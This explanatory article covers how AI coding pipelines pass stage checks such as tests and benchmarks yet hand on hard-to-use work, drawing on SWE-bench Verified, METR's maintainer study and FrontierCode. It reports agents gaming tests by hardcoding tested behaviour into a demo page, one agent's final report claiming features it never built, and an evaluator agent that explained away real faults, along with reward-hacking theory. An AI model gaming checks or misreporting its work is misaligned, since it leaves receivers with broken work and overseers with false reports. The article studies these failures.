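# Judging AI agents' work by how usable it is to the next stage

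## Stages, checks and handoffs in AI pipelines

AI systems now do a good deal of work in stages. One language model drafts a plan, another writes code from it, a person or a third model reviews the code, and months later someone else has to change it. Each stage usually has its own check, such as a set of tests, a score or a reviewer's approval. Passing that check is weak evidence of how usable the work will be to the next person or model. Code can pass all its tests and still break as soon as someone extends it, and unfinished work can arrive without a record of what was tried or what remains to be done. Most experiments on this problem date from 2026, though programmers have complained about it in human work for decades.

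### One bug, four stages

SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `kernS` turns text into a mathematical expression. A user reported that the function crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code read the variable `kern` before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces the report as an example of a clear and fair task for an AI. Suppose a team sends this report through a pipeline. A planning agent works out what to change. A coding agent (a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps) writes the change. A reviewer accepts or rejects it, and a year later another coding agent extends `kernS` to handle a new kind of input.

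| Stage | What it receives | Its own check | What the next stage needs from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The user's report and the code | The plan covers the reported crash | The cause, the intended behaviour, and what to leave alone |
| Write | The plan and the code | The tests pass | A change that is easy to judge, with the reasons for it |
| Review | The change, the plan and the test results | The reviewer has no objection left | Code that fits the rest of the project, and a note of any doubts |
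| Extend | The function as it now stands, and any notes that survive | The new tests and the old ones pass | Much the same, for whoever comes after |

The coding agent could stop the crash by making sure that `kern` has a value whenever the function reads it, or by catching the error and passing the text to SymPy's general-purpose parser as a fallback. The real fix came with a one-line test that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals `2*x/(x-1)`. Either patch (a set of code changes) should pass that test, and a hurried reviewer might well accept either. But if the extending agent makes a mistake in the version with the fallback during the last stage, the fallback may catch the new error too and return the other parser's answer. The new feature then works on some inputs and silently fails on others, and the agent has to search for a cause that a crash would have revealed immediately.

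A *stage* is one step of a pipeline, in which an AI agent or a person takes an input and produces work for a later step. Earlier stages are *upstream* of it and later ones are *downstream*. The *handoff* is the transfer of the work, with any accompanying notes or logs, from one stage to the next, and the *receiver* is the agent or person who must use, extend, check or finish it. A *stage check* is the test or score used to decide, from a stage's output alone, whether that stage counts as complete. *Downstream usability* is how well, and with how much effort, a receiver can do its own task with the work it was given. The two `kernS` patches do equally well on the stage check but differ in downstream usability.

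Some stages in an AI pipeline are part of the job itself, while others only reflect how the system organises its work. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out digital work, distinguishes them by whether the result depends on the stage. A financial forecast that needs a manager's approval cannot take effect without it, so approval is part of the job. A research system that searches first and then adds citations has only chosen one way to organise its work, and the client would be just as happy with any other that gave an equally well-sourced answer. The difference affects who notices a bad handoff. A manager who cannot understand a forecast will send it back, but between two internal stages there may be nobody to object unless the designer adds a check.

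In March 2026, an engineer at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a design with three agents. A planner turns a prompt of one to four sentences into a product specification, a generator builds the application, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. The agents communicate by writing files for one another. Before each chunk of work, the generator and the evaluator negotiate a contract defining "done". The contract for one chunk, a level editor in a game-making program, had 27 criteria.

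The engineer told the planner to avoid detailed technical decisions, fearing that a mistake in the specification would cascade into everything built on it. A check that rewarded detail would have given this plan a lower score, even though its vagueness was meant to help the next stage.

The engineer also gave the game-maker prompt to a single agent. Its application looked plausible, but the characters on the screen did not respond to input. The pipeline produced a playable game, at more than twenty times the cost. This is only one comparison, judged by the person who built the pipeline. The pipeline also needed several rounds of tuning to reach this result. In early runs, its evaluator found real faults, then explained them away as minor and approved the work.

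### Correct work, changeable work and a usable record

Different receivers need different things from a handoff. Someone who only runs `kernS` needs it to be correct, someone who has to extend it needs code that is easy to change, and an agent that takes over halfway through the repair needs to know what has happened so far. Work can meet one of these needs well and another poorly, and two recent experiments separate them.

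Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, define maintainability as how well code can be modified and extended over time. They remove the bodies of some functions from a project and have an agent rewrite them. The original human code and the agent's replacement both pass the tests for the existing behaviour. They then give an agent the same follow-on task on each version and count how often it succeeds. Since both versions pass the same tests, a gap in success must come from something those tests do not cover, or from chance, as each agent made only one attempt per task and version.

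In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) test the effect of the record separately from that of the code. They interrupt a coding agent partway through a task, freeze the code, and give it to a second agent. The second agent gets the code alone or with the first agent's full log, a free-form summary, or a structured note. The code is identical in all four conditions, so differences in how the second agent performs come from the record. They call the extra effort caused by a poor record *handoff debt*, which includes inspecting files again, rerunning tests and trying to guess what the first agent was doing.

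A useful record has to cover more than the list of changed files. KC and Budathoki's structured note has fields for test evidence, remaining uncertainty, the risk of undoing a change and how to verify the result. It can also be hard to tell whether the job is finished. They interrupted the first agent at 181 points, and at 61 of these the code already solved the task, so the receiver needed only to leave the solution intact. A receiver also shouldn't rely on the notes alone. In the experiment, KC and Budathoki instructed the second agent to treat them as historical evidence and inspect the code before relying on them.

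Outside code, a vague record can do direct harm. Xu and colleagues distinguish between actions an agent has attempted, actions the software has acknowledged, actions that have changed the target, and actions whose effect someone has checked against the requirement. "Sent the client the revised figures" could mean any of the four. A receiver who guesses wrong may send the figures a second time or leave them unsent.

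Some of what a receiver needs is also in people's heads. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, describes a student team whose software project stalled in week eight of a course because simple changes kept breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when questioned, none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were meant to fit together, and they had not written the reasons down. Storey distinguishes cognitive debt, a team's loss of shared understanding, from intent debt, the absence of written goals, constraints and reasons. Cleaning up the code would not have rescued that team, but Storey's evidence is an anecdote and a reading of the literature, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

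In the user study *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), 54 computer science students built a website using either an agent that edited their code directly or a chatbot that left the writing to them. The students with the agent finished the first task more accurately but scored substantially lower on questions about their own code. When they had to extend that code without the agent, they did not do much better than the chatbot group. The study's explanation is that they started from better code but understood it less, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

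Downstream usability depends on both the work and the receiver. Even among AI receivers, KC and Budathoki found no single ranking of logs, summaries and structured notes that held for all three models they tried. A score for "handoff quality" is therefore incomplete unless it names the receiver.

### Technical debt

Code that works now can cause hidden problems later, which programmers call technical debt. The debt metaphor comes from Cunningham (1992), *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building a program for managers of short-term securities. He observed that immature code may work well and satisfy the customer completely, but too much of it makes a program impossible to master. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote. A little debt speeds up development if the programmers soon repay it by rewriting the code. Until they do, every minute they spend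 on not-quite-right code counts as interest.

*A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management* (2026) gives the definition that a group of researchers later settled on: *technical debt* consists of design or implementation choices that are convenient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible. According to the guide, the debt is therefore harmless if nobody is going to change the code again. A quick script for a single analysis may be ugly without harming anyone, which is a decent reason not to require every stage's output to be usable downstream.

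This complicates attempts to count the debt that AI leaves behind. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined about 302,600 code changes explicitly marked as AI-authored, from 6,299 public repositories. Automated code checkers, run on the files before and after each change, found 484,366 new issues. Of these, 89.3% were "code smells", patterns that tend to make code harder to maintain without necessarily making it wrong. Of the issues tracked, 22.7% remained in the latest version of the project.

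That is good evidence that many flaws outlive the change that introduced them, but much weaker evidence of how much they hinder later work. A surviving issue adds no work if nobody opens the file again, and code checkers don't detect missing explanations of the sort that stopped Storey's students. To learn how much trouble a piece of work causes its receiver, somebody has to watch a receiver try to use it.

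### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

The most common stage check in this research is the one in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task began as a real issue, a written report of a bug or a request, that a developer resolved with a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a patch into the project. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) explains that the agent receives the text of the issue and the repository (the project's code and files) as it stood before the fix. The graders withhold the human patch and the tests.

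Grading then uses two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. For `kernS`, this set is the one-line test above. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and must keep passing, which guards against a fix that breaks something else. The agent resolves the task only if every test in both sets passes.

This procedure doesn't test whether a maintainer would want the patch or whether anybody could build on it. Most of the patches are also tiny. Annotators judged that 39% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour, and Brand and Denain report that the human fixes in those two groups changed 5 and 14 lines on average. A five-line fix leaves little room for bad architecture, so handoff problems are less likely to show up in this benchmark than in work that needs larger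 patches.

SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the best models well. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks when the benchmark appeared in August 2024, and by February 2026 the top score had reached 80.9%. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting results on the benchmark because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests it audited rejected correct fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor, but has since estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

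Researchers still use these tasks to study handoffs because each one comes with a real project, a human solution known to work, and tests that a computer can run thousands of times. This lets an experimenter split a task in two and vary what the second half starts from. KC and Budathoki got their 181 interruption points from 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Patel and colleagues used 441 tasks from the same set alongside three other benchmarks. Such a comparison can still be valid despite some contamination, since the same model faces the same task in every condition. However, contamination could still bias the results, because a model that partly remembers the human fix may find that fix easier to apply to the human code it was written for.

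### From scores to behaviour

Grades like these also shape the models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. If the score depends only on whether the tests pass, the model gets better at whatever makes tests pass, including fallbacks like the one in `kernS`. This training does nothing to discourage such fallbacks, because the score doesn't include any trouble they cause a year later.

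The remaining questions are how to measure a handoff and how to assign responsibility for it. Evaluators can ask receivers for their verdict, run the next stage to see whether it succeeds, follow the work through a long series of changes, or measure the effort the receiver spends. Responsibility can be hard to assign because, when the extended `kernS` starts returning wrong answers, the planner, the coder, the reviewer and the extender may each point to a check that they passed.

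## How work passes its check and still fails the next stage

Work can pass its check and still delay the next stage because the check leaves out something the receiver needs. If people then choose or train models by that check, the work shifts towards what the check covers. The resulting problems lower a later stage's score, so people will usually look for the fault in that stage.

Suppose a team is choosing between two coding agents for the first stage of a two-stage pipeline. Agent A's work passes the check on 95% of tasks, and the next stage succeeds on 60% of the work that passes. Agent B's work passes on 90% of tasks, and the next stage succeeds on 80% of the work that passes. The pipeline succeeds only when both stages do, so its success rate is 0.95 × 0.60 = 57% with A and 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% with B. A team that compared the agents only by how often they pass the check would choose A.

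| Out of 100 tasks | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|
| The work fails its check | 5 | 10 |
| The work passes, then the next stage fails | 38 | 18 |
| Both stages succeed | 57 | 72 |

With A, the team sees half as many failures at the check as with B, but more than twice as many after it. Someone who watches only the second stage will see it fail on 40% of its inputs and may try to repair it, although that stage is the same in both pipelines. Retries widen the gap in success rates. If the first stage can keep trying until its work passes, and later attempts are as usable as first ones, the pipeline's success rate approaches 60% with A and 80% with B.

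### What the tests leave out

In *Needle in the Repo*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 21 small C++ projects to expose such omissions. In each project, an AI has to make a change, which it can do cleanly or by a tempting shortcut. Hidden tests check how the program behaves, and a separate script checks how the code is organised.

In one project, the AI has to extend a function called `add` to four number types in three steps: `int`, then `float` and `double`, then `long long`. A single C++ template can cover every type, but 17 of the 23 models and agents in the study wrote a separate copy of the function for each type. Their code passed every test, because the tests only compare sums. It failed the structural check, because each further type would need another copy and another change to the library.

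A reviewer might reasonably let four one-line copies through, but mistakes in other projects in the set could matter more. In one project, 15 of the 23 wrote working code in which a function that should only hand data to the next module also did work belonging to that module. Across the whole study, 64 of 483 attempts passed the behaviour tests but failed the structural check. Those 64 were about 27% of the attempts that passed the behaviour tests.

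*SWE-Gate* (2026) found a similar share with a different method, adding tests for constraints of the kind that come up in code review. Four models produced 644 patches that passed the functional tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) broke a constraint, even though the models had received the constraints with the task. Both results depend on what the researchers thought a later developer would need. Neither study measured how much extra work the failures would cause.

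### How selection and effort move towards the check

Many systems let a model attempt a task repeatedly and keep an attempt that passes. This can favour bad work even when the model isn't trying to cheat. If the tests accept every right answer and one in five wrong answers, only about 5% of passing attempts are wrong when 80% of all attempts are right. On a harder task, where only 10% of attempts are right, that share rises to 64%.

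*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found this pattern on standard programming problems with weak tests. Models solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, and answers that passed on the remaining, harder tasks were more likely to be wrong. If a wrong answer that passes does enough harm relative to the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts is zero.

Choosing solutions by code quality also has risks. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) had models write several solutions, then picked one using a ranking based largely on an automated code checker. For two of the models, generating more solutions lowered correctness on hidden tests. The loss may be partly specific to the benchmark, since none of the techniques measurably changed correctness on newer contest problems. Kadam also reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and found that only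 70 measured any aspect of quality other than the one they targeted, so most can't show whether improving one aspect worsened another.

Effort can shift in the same way while an agent works. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table as a reusable library, and scored the results with 222 behaviour tests. Without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 of them. With access, 11 of 12 runs scored 221 or 222.

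The tests operated a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In 7 of the 12 runs with access, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. The researchers confirmed this by disabling library code. In one such run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed after the library's resizing code was disabled. The same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail in a run whose demo used the library.

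One agent's final report listed sorting, selection and resizing as implemented, but the agent had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. The instructions had explicitly asked for reusable parts, and anyone who took over the work to reuse the library would have found none. Effort shifted even in runs that kept the library. The Claude agent wrote 10 or 11 files of its own tests in each run without access and none in any run with access. These are 18 runs on one task, too few to say how common the behaviour is.

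*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found a related gap across 30 larger programming tasks. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests of individual features but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features. The gap tended to grow with program size, and giving agents more search steps didn't reliably close it.

### The multitask model

Economists have studied the same problem in human work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with the dispute over paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

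In the two-task version of the model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort between two tasks, only one of which the employer can measure. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured output, and adds effort to the measured task until the bonus for a little more would only just make up for the burden of the extra work. The tasks compete if effort on one makes effort on the other harder, as when both draw on the same limited attention. In that case, a higher bonus reduces effort on the unmeasured task.

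The best bonus depends on how much of the unmeasured work it displaces. Let b₁ be the value to the employer of one more unit of measured work and b₂ the value of one more unit of unmeasured work. Let k be the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. (In the paper's notation, k is C₁₂/C₂₂, a ratio of second derivatives of the worker's cost.) If measurement is exact and the worker does some of both tasks, the formula reduces to:

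best bonus = b₁ − k × b₂

With b₁ = 10 and b₂ = 8, the best bonus is 10 if the tasks don't affect each other, 6 if k is 0.5, and 2 if k is 1. If the tasks help each other, k is negative and the best bonus is above 10. The best bonus is smaller when measurement is noisy, because a risk-averse worker wants compensation for uncertain pay.

Sometimes the best bonus is zero, even when part of the work can be measured. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and work done without any care is worthless. The contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus, and he minds only his total effort, not how it is divided between speed and care. If the owner offers any bonus for speed, he puts all his effort into speed, because care earns him nothing extra. On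 a fixed wage, he has no reason to favour either and will divide his effort as the owner asks, so the fixed wage is better for the owner.

Another remedy in the paper is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest, with weaker ones. A pipeline designer could similarly have a separate agent tidy the code. This works only for properties that someone can add afterwards, which rules out the reasons for a design if nobody recorded them.

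### How far the model applies to AI

An AI model receives no wage and needs no compensation for risk, and we need not assume it dislikes effort. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the private cost of effort with a fixed budget that the AI divides among properties of its work, only some of which the evaluation covers. A number λ between 0 and 1 expresses how far the AI's behaviour follows the evaluation instead of the designer's actual goals.

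In this version, an unmeasured property has a weight of (1 − λ) times its true value, and a measured property has that weight plus λ times its reward. Suppose two properties each have a true value of 1, and the evaluation measures only one of them, with a reward of 1. If λ is 0.5, the measured property has a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one has a weight of 0.5. If quality also grows with the square root of effort, the measured property gets 80% of the effort, although an even split would be best. If λ is 0.9, it gets 99%.

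Wang and Huang prove that unmeasured properties tend to lose out whenever λ is above zero, but the proof assumes that properties compete for a fixed budget. They accept that the distortion weakens when the same effort improves both a measured and an unmeasured property, and that their result doesn't apply when the evaluation covers everything. The `add` example doesn't fit the budget assumption well either, since one template is shorter than four copies. In that example, the tests' failure to favour the tidier version is enough to explain the result.

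Training a model to write better-quality code sometimes makes the code less correct, at least in small models trained on 200 problems. In *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) trained three small language models with and without a reward for code quality. The reward raised the quality score of all three. Correctness rose from 57% to 69% in one model, barely changed in another, and fell from 31% to 22% in the smallest. Human judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the first model's quality-trained code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons.

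The fixed wage has no exact counterpart in training. A contractor on a fixed wage still follows instructions, while a model that gets the same reward for every attempt learns nothing from it and keeps its existing habits. A closer equivalent of a weaker incentive is to optimise less, by stopping training earlier or choosing among fewer attempts. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a 2022 experiment in which researchers optimised against one score while tracking quality with another. Quality can rise, peak and then fall while the optimised score keeps climbing, which suggests that some pressure is better than none. However, the experiment's measure of "true" quality was itself a model's score. Another option is to reward the next stage's success as well, though an earlier stage may then learn to make later checks easy to pass.

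### Options that did nothing

The harm from an omission can stay hidden until someone uses the work for its real purpose. In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) had a pipeline of AI agents rebuild ten standard Linux programs from their manuals. Some agents turned each manual into a list of features and a set of tests, and others designed, wrote and audited the program.

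One of the programs was `less`, which displays text one screen at a time. The agents' version accepted and stored 11 command-line options but never used them. The options were still unused after four audits and a test suite in which 1,217 of 1,221 tests passed. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option did anything. The design handed to the coding agent had correctly noted that several of the options needed a way to scroll the text gradually, but the agent never built it, and no check caught the omission.

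The rebuilt version of `make`, a program that builds other software from source code, did worse. It passed all the tests the agents had written and more than 20 audits, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. The researchers discovered this when they tried to build the Linux kernel and 17 other packages with it. Finding and fixing the missing features took about another week. The tests and the program came from the same specification, so anything the agents overlooked in the manual could be missing from both. Extra work like this can also build up when an agent keeps extending its own work.

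When the researchers fed random inputs to the finished programs, they found 5 distinct crashes or hangs in the AI-written versions and 19 in the established human-written ones. But a program that handles strange input well can still lack features its users need.

### Checks that reject good work

Adding stricter tests to catch these failures can also reject work that the next stage could have used. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, for example, OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model didn't consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the 138.

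In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test file imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A correct fix that uses another name fails before the tests run. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, one human patch fixed three problems with SymPy's `nthroot_mod` function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

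OpenAI picked tasks that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Still, the company considered 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. According to Kadam, the best system had reached 97% by September 2026. That leaves about 15 failures, so the system must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks. It may have guessed some of the missing details, but memory of the published fixes probably helped. On one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

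Structural checks can make the same mistake. One check by Zhu and colleagues identifies a particular kind of interface partly by names such as `SortView`, so it could reject a sound design that uses different names. They tested their checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses to reduce this risk.

False rejections also affect what models learn. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) filtered a model's training code with one to four automatically generated tests. Using two tests instead of one raised the trained model's accuracy by 3 percentage points, but using more than two lowered it. Stricter filtering tended to leave simpler solutions for the model to train on.

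In the example of agents A and B, false rejections could make the check even more misleading. Suppose 5 of B's 10 rejected pieces of work were sound, and the next stage would have succeeded on 80% of them. Accepting those 5 would raise the pipeline's success rate from 72% to 76%.

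## Asking the receiver whether the work is acceptable

Showing the work to the people who would have to deal with it afterwards can reveal what a check misses. In open-source software, these are the maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes enter a project and then look after the code. They already judge other people's work when they merge a pull request or ask for changes.

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' verdicts on AI patches with the grades from SWE-bench Verified. It estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the benchmark's tests.

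### METR's maintainer study

METR recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The four maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests written by GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pull requests covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the pull requests, and METR included the other 31 to see how often good work fails the tests.

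The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub, where they normally work, in a private copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had originally merged, and spread different patches for the same issue over separate rounds. For each patch, the maintainers accepted it or requested changes, gave a main reason for any rejection, and estimated how far it had progressed towards something they would merge. They also recorded their reviewing time.

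METR made the AI patches easier to accept by deleting stray debugging files before the review and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which the agents hadn't been asked to write. The maintainers worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request, knowing only that the patch had passed a set of tests.

### The human baseline

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches, although their own projects had merged them all. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%.

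Averaged over the five models, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate, or 24.2 points below after adjustment. These gaps imply that about 58% of all attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would accept about 23% of all attempts, or 33% after adjustment. On those averages, maintainers would reject about 60% of the passing patches, or a little over 40% after adjustment, so METR's "roughly half" is a fair but loose summary.

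These figures are based on the assumption that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. In a side check that supports this assumption, METR looked at 27 tasks with failing patches and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but OpenAI had picked tasks because its model struggled with them.

Dividing by 68% also assumes that maintainers reject good patches at the same rate whoever wrote them, and that they never accept a bad one. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean that about 41% of the patches were good, not 50%. The baseline is also only 47 patches, so the maintainers' true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted score between 42% and 62%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty.

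The progress estimates avoid some of these problems. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least 80% of the way to something they would merge, so many of those they turned down needed only small changes. METR's figures imply that only about 59% of the AI patches that passed the tests got that far. Small final changes therefore don't fully account for the difference between AI and human work.

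### Reasons for rejection, and the trend

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the issue even though they passed its tests. Reviewers can therefore show that a passing test result was wrong, as well as identify problems the tests don't cover.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, for example, test scores clearly improved but maintainers' acceptance barely rose, because many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but were rejected only for poor code quality. The next step, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models.

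METR also asked whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments is growing. The table gives the size of the gap and its yearly growth, with standard errors in brackets. As a rough rule, a figure less than two standard errors from zero could easily be due to chance.

| Patches compared | Gap, in percentage points | Yearly growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, adjusted | 24.2 (2.7) | 9.6 (5.5) |
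| All five models, unadjusted | 34.9 (2.2) | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that were the best at release, adjusted | 20.6 (3.0) | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Only scikit-learn, adjusted | 18.3 (4.6) | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Only Sphinx, adjusted | 23.3 (4.1) | 21.4 (7.6) |

The gap appears in every row, but it doesn't grow in all of them. In scikit-learn, the estimate suggests that it shrinks. METR calls the evidence for a trend weak, and five models could hardly provide strong evidence.

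METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the baseline the AI patches were compared against. The human fixes were small, averaging about 17 changed lines. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the 24-point gap doesn't describe the models of late 2026.

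### Turning maintainers' standards into a grader

METR's method needs a person to read every patch, so it is slow to repeat for each new model. Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, had maintainers write down their standards once and then automated the grading. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or over 6,000 hours in all.

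The agent receives a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing and style. It has to infer the rest from the code, as a new human contributor would. Several kinds of checks then determine the grade.

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Hidden tests, which a language model can adapt to the names and wording the agent chose |
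| It builds cleanly and breaks nothing else | Build, style and test commands |
| The agent's own tests are meaningful | The agent's tests must fail on the old code |
| The patch changes no more than it needs to | Limits on which files may change and on the size of the change |
| The code fits the project | A language model compares the patch with written criteria |

Adapting the tests should prevent false rejections like the `get_annotation` one in SWE-bench Verified. However, a model that rewrites tests to suit a patch might also remove the part that would have exposed a real bug.

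Each item in the rubric (the list of grading criteria) is either a *blocker*, meaning the maintainer would refuse a patch that fails it, or a lesser sign of quality. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other patch scores the weighted share of the rubric it satisfies. Suppose a model attempts a task five times. Two attempts fail a blocker, and the other three score 80%, 90% and 100%. The model's pass rate is 60% and its average score is 54%.

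Blockers seem to account for most of the points models lose. In June, Cognition (2026) reported a pass rate of 57.6% and a score of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 on the full set of tasks. If both figures come from the same setting, the attempts that passed scored about 93% on average.

A blocker can be subtle. In one task, the agent has to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. When a warning ran over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and the rest directly to `std::cerr`, the program's standard error output. The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING()`, but the patch fails. Lu and colleagues explain that the code now relies on the function also writing to `std::cerr`, so a later change to the function could send the first line somewhere else.

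### How Cognition tests its graders

A rubric can pass bad work or fail good work, so each task's author has to test it for both errors. The author first acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, with Devin suggesting further tricks. Then the author writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one, and loosens the rubric if that solution fails.

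A rubric can separate correct patches from incorrect ones and still rank two acceptable patches badly, so partial scores need another test. The task's author writes four solutions that should earn different scores between 0 and 100%, to check whether the rubric separates them. A senior contributor and a Cognition researcher then review the whole task, and researchers also solve a random sample of tasks themselves.

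The main evidence that this works is a comparison with other benchmarks, which Lu and colleagues describe in two ways. In one place, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower false-positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning it accepts wrong solutions less often. In another, they say it makes 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks". Misclassifications would also include good solutions wrongly rejected. The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), an outside commentary, uses the first reading and calls the figure the benchmark's real selling point if it holds up.

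FrontierCode also lacks a human baseline like METR's. Lu and colleagues don't report what the projects' original human pull requests would score. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches they saw, so that score could be well below 100%, and a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing it.

### Scores from June to November 2026

In June, Claude Opus 4.8 was the best model on the first version of FrontierCode, scoring 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 (a subset called Main) and 13.4% on the hardest 50. By September, several models had scored about 50% on Main in FrontierCode 1.1, a revised version that gives zero to runs that take solutions from the internet.

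Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, is harder than version 1.1. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and have 43% more blockers, and its reference solutions change 89% more lines on average. Every model that Cognition ran on both versions scored lower on the new one.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
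| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

Scores on different versions can't be compared, because these models did not get worse in October. The ranking changed too, with SWE-2, Cognition's own model, falling from third of the eight models on version 1.1 to sixth on version 2.0.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on version 2.0, as Franzen reported in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 41.1%, though Fable ran at very high effort and Carbon at medium. At its maximum effort setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the cheaper setting below it.

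Version 2.0 also puts more weight on "thoroughness", which covers requirements that an agent should work out for itself. If the report describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both. It is reasonable to expect this of a colleague, but testing for it comes close to the fault in SWE-bench Verified's `nthroot_mod` task, whose tests went beyond its description. Such a test is fair only if the code gives the agent enough information to infer the missing requirement. The benchmark also penalises patches that change too much, so the maintainer has to judge which extra changes are needed and which are excessive.

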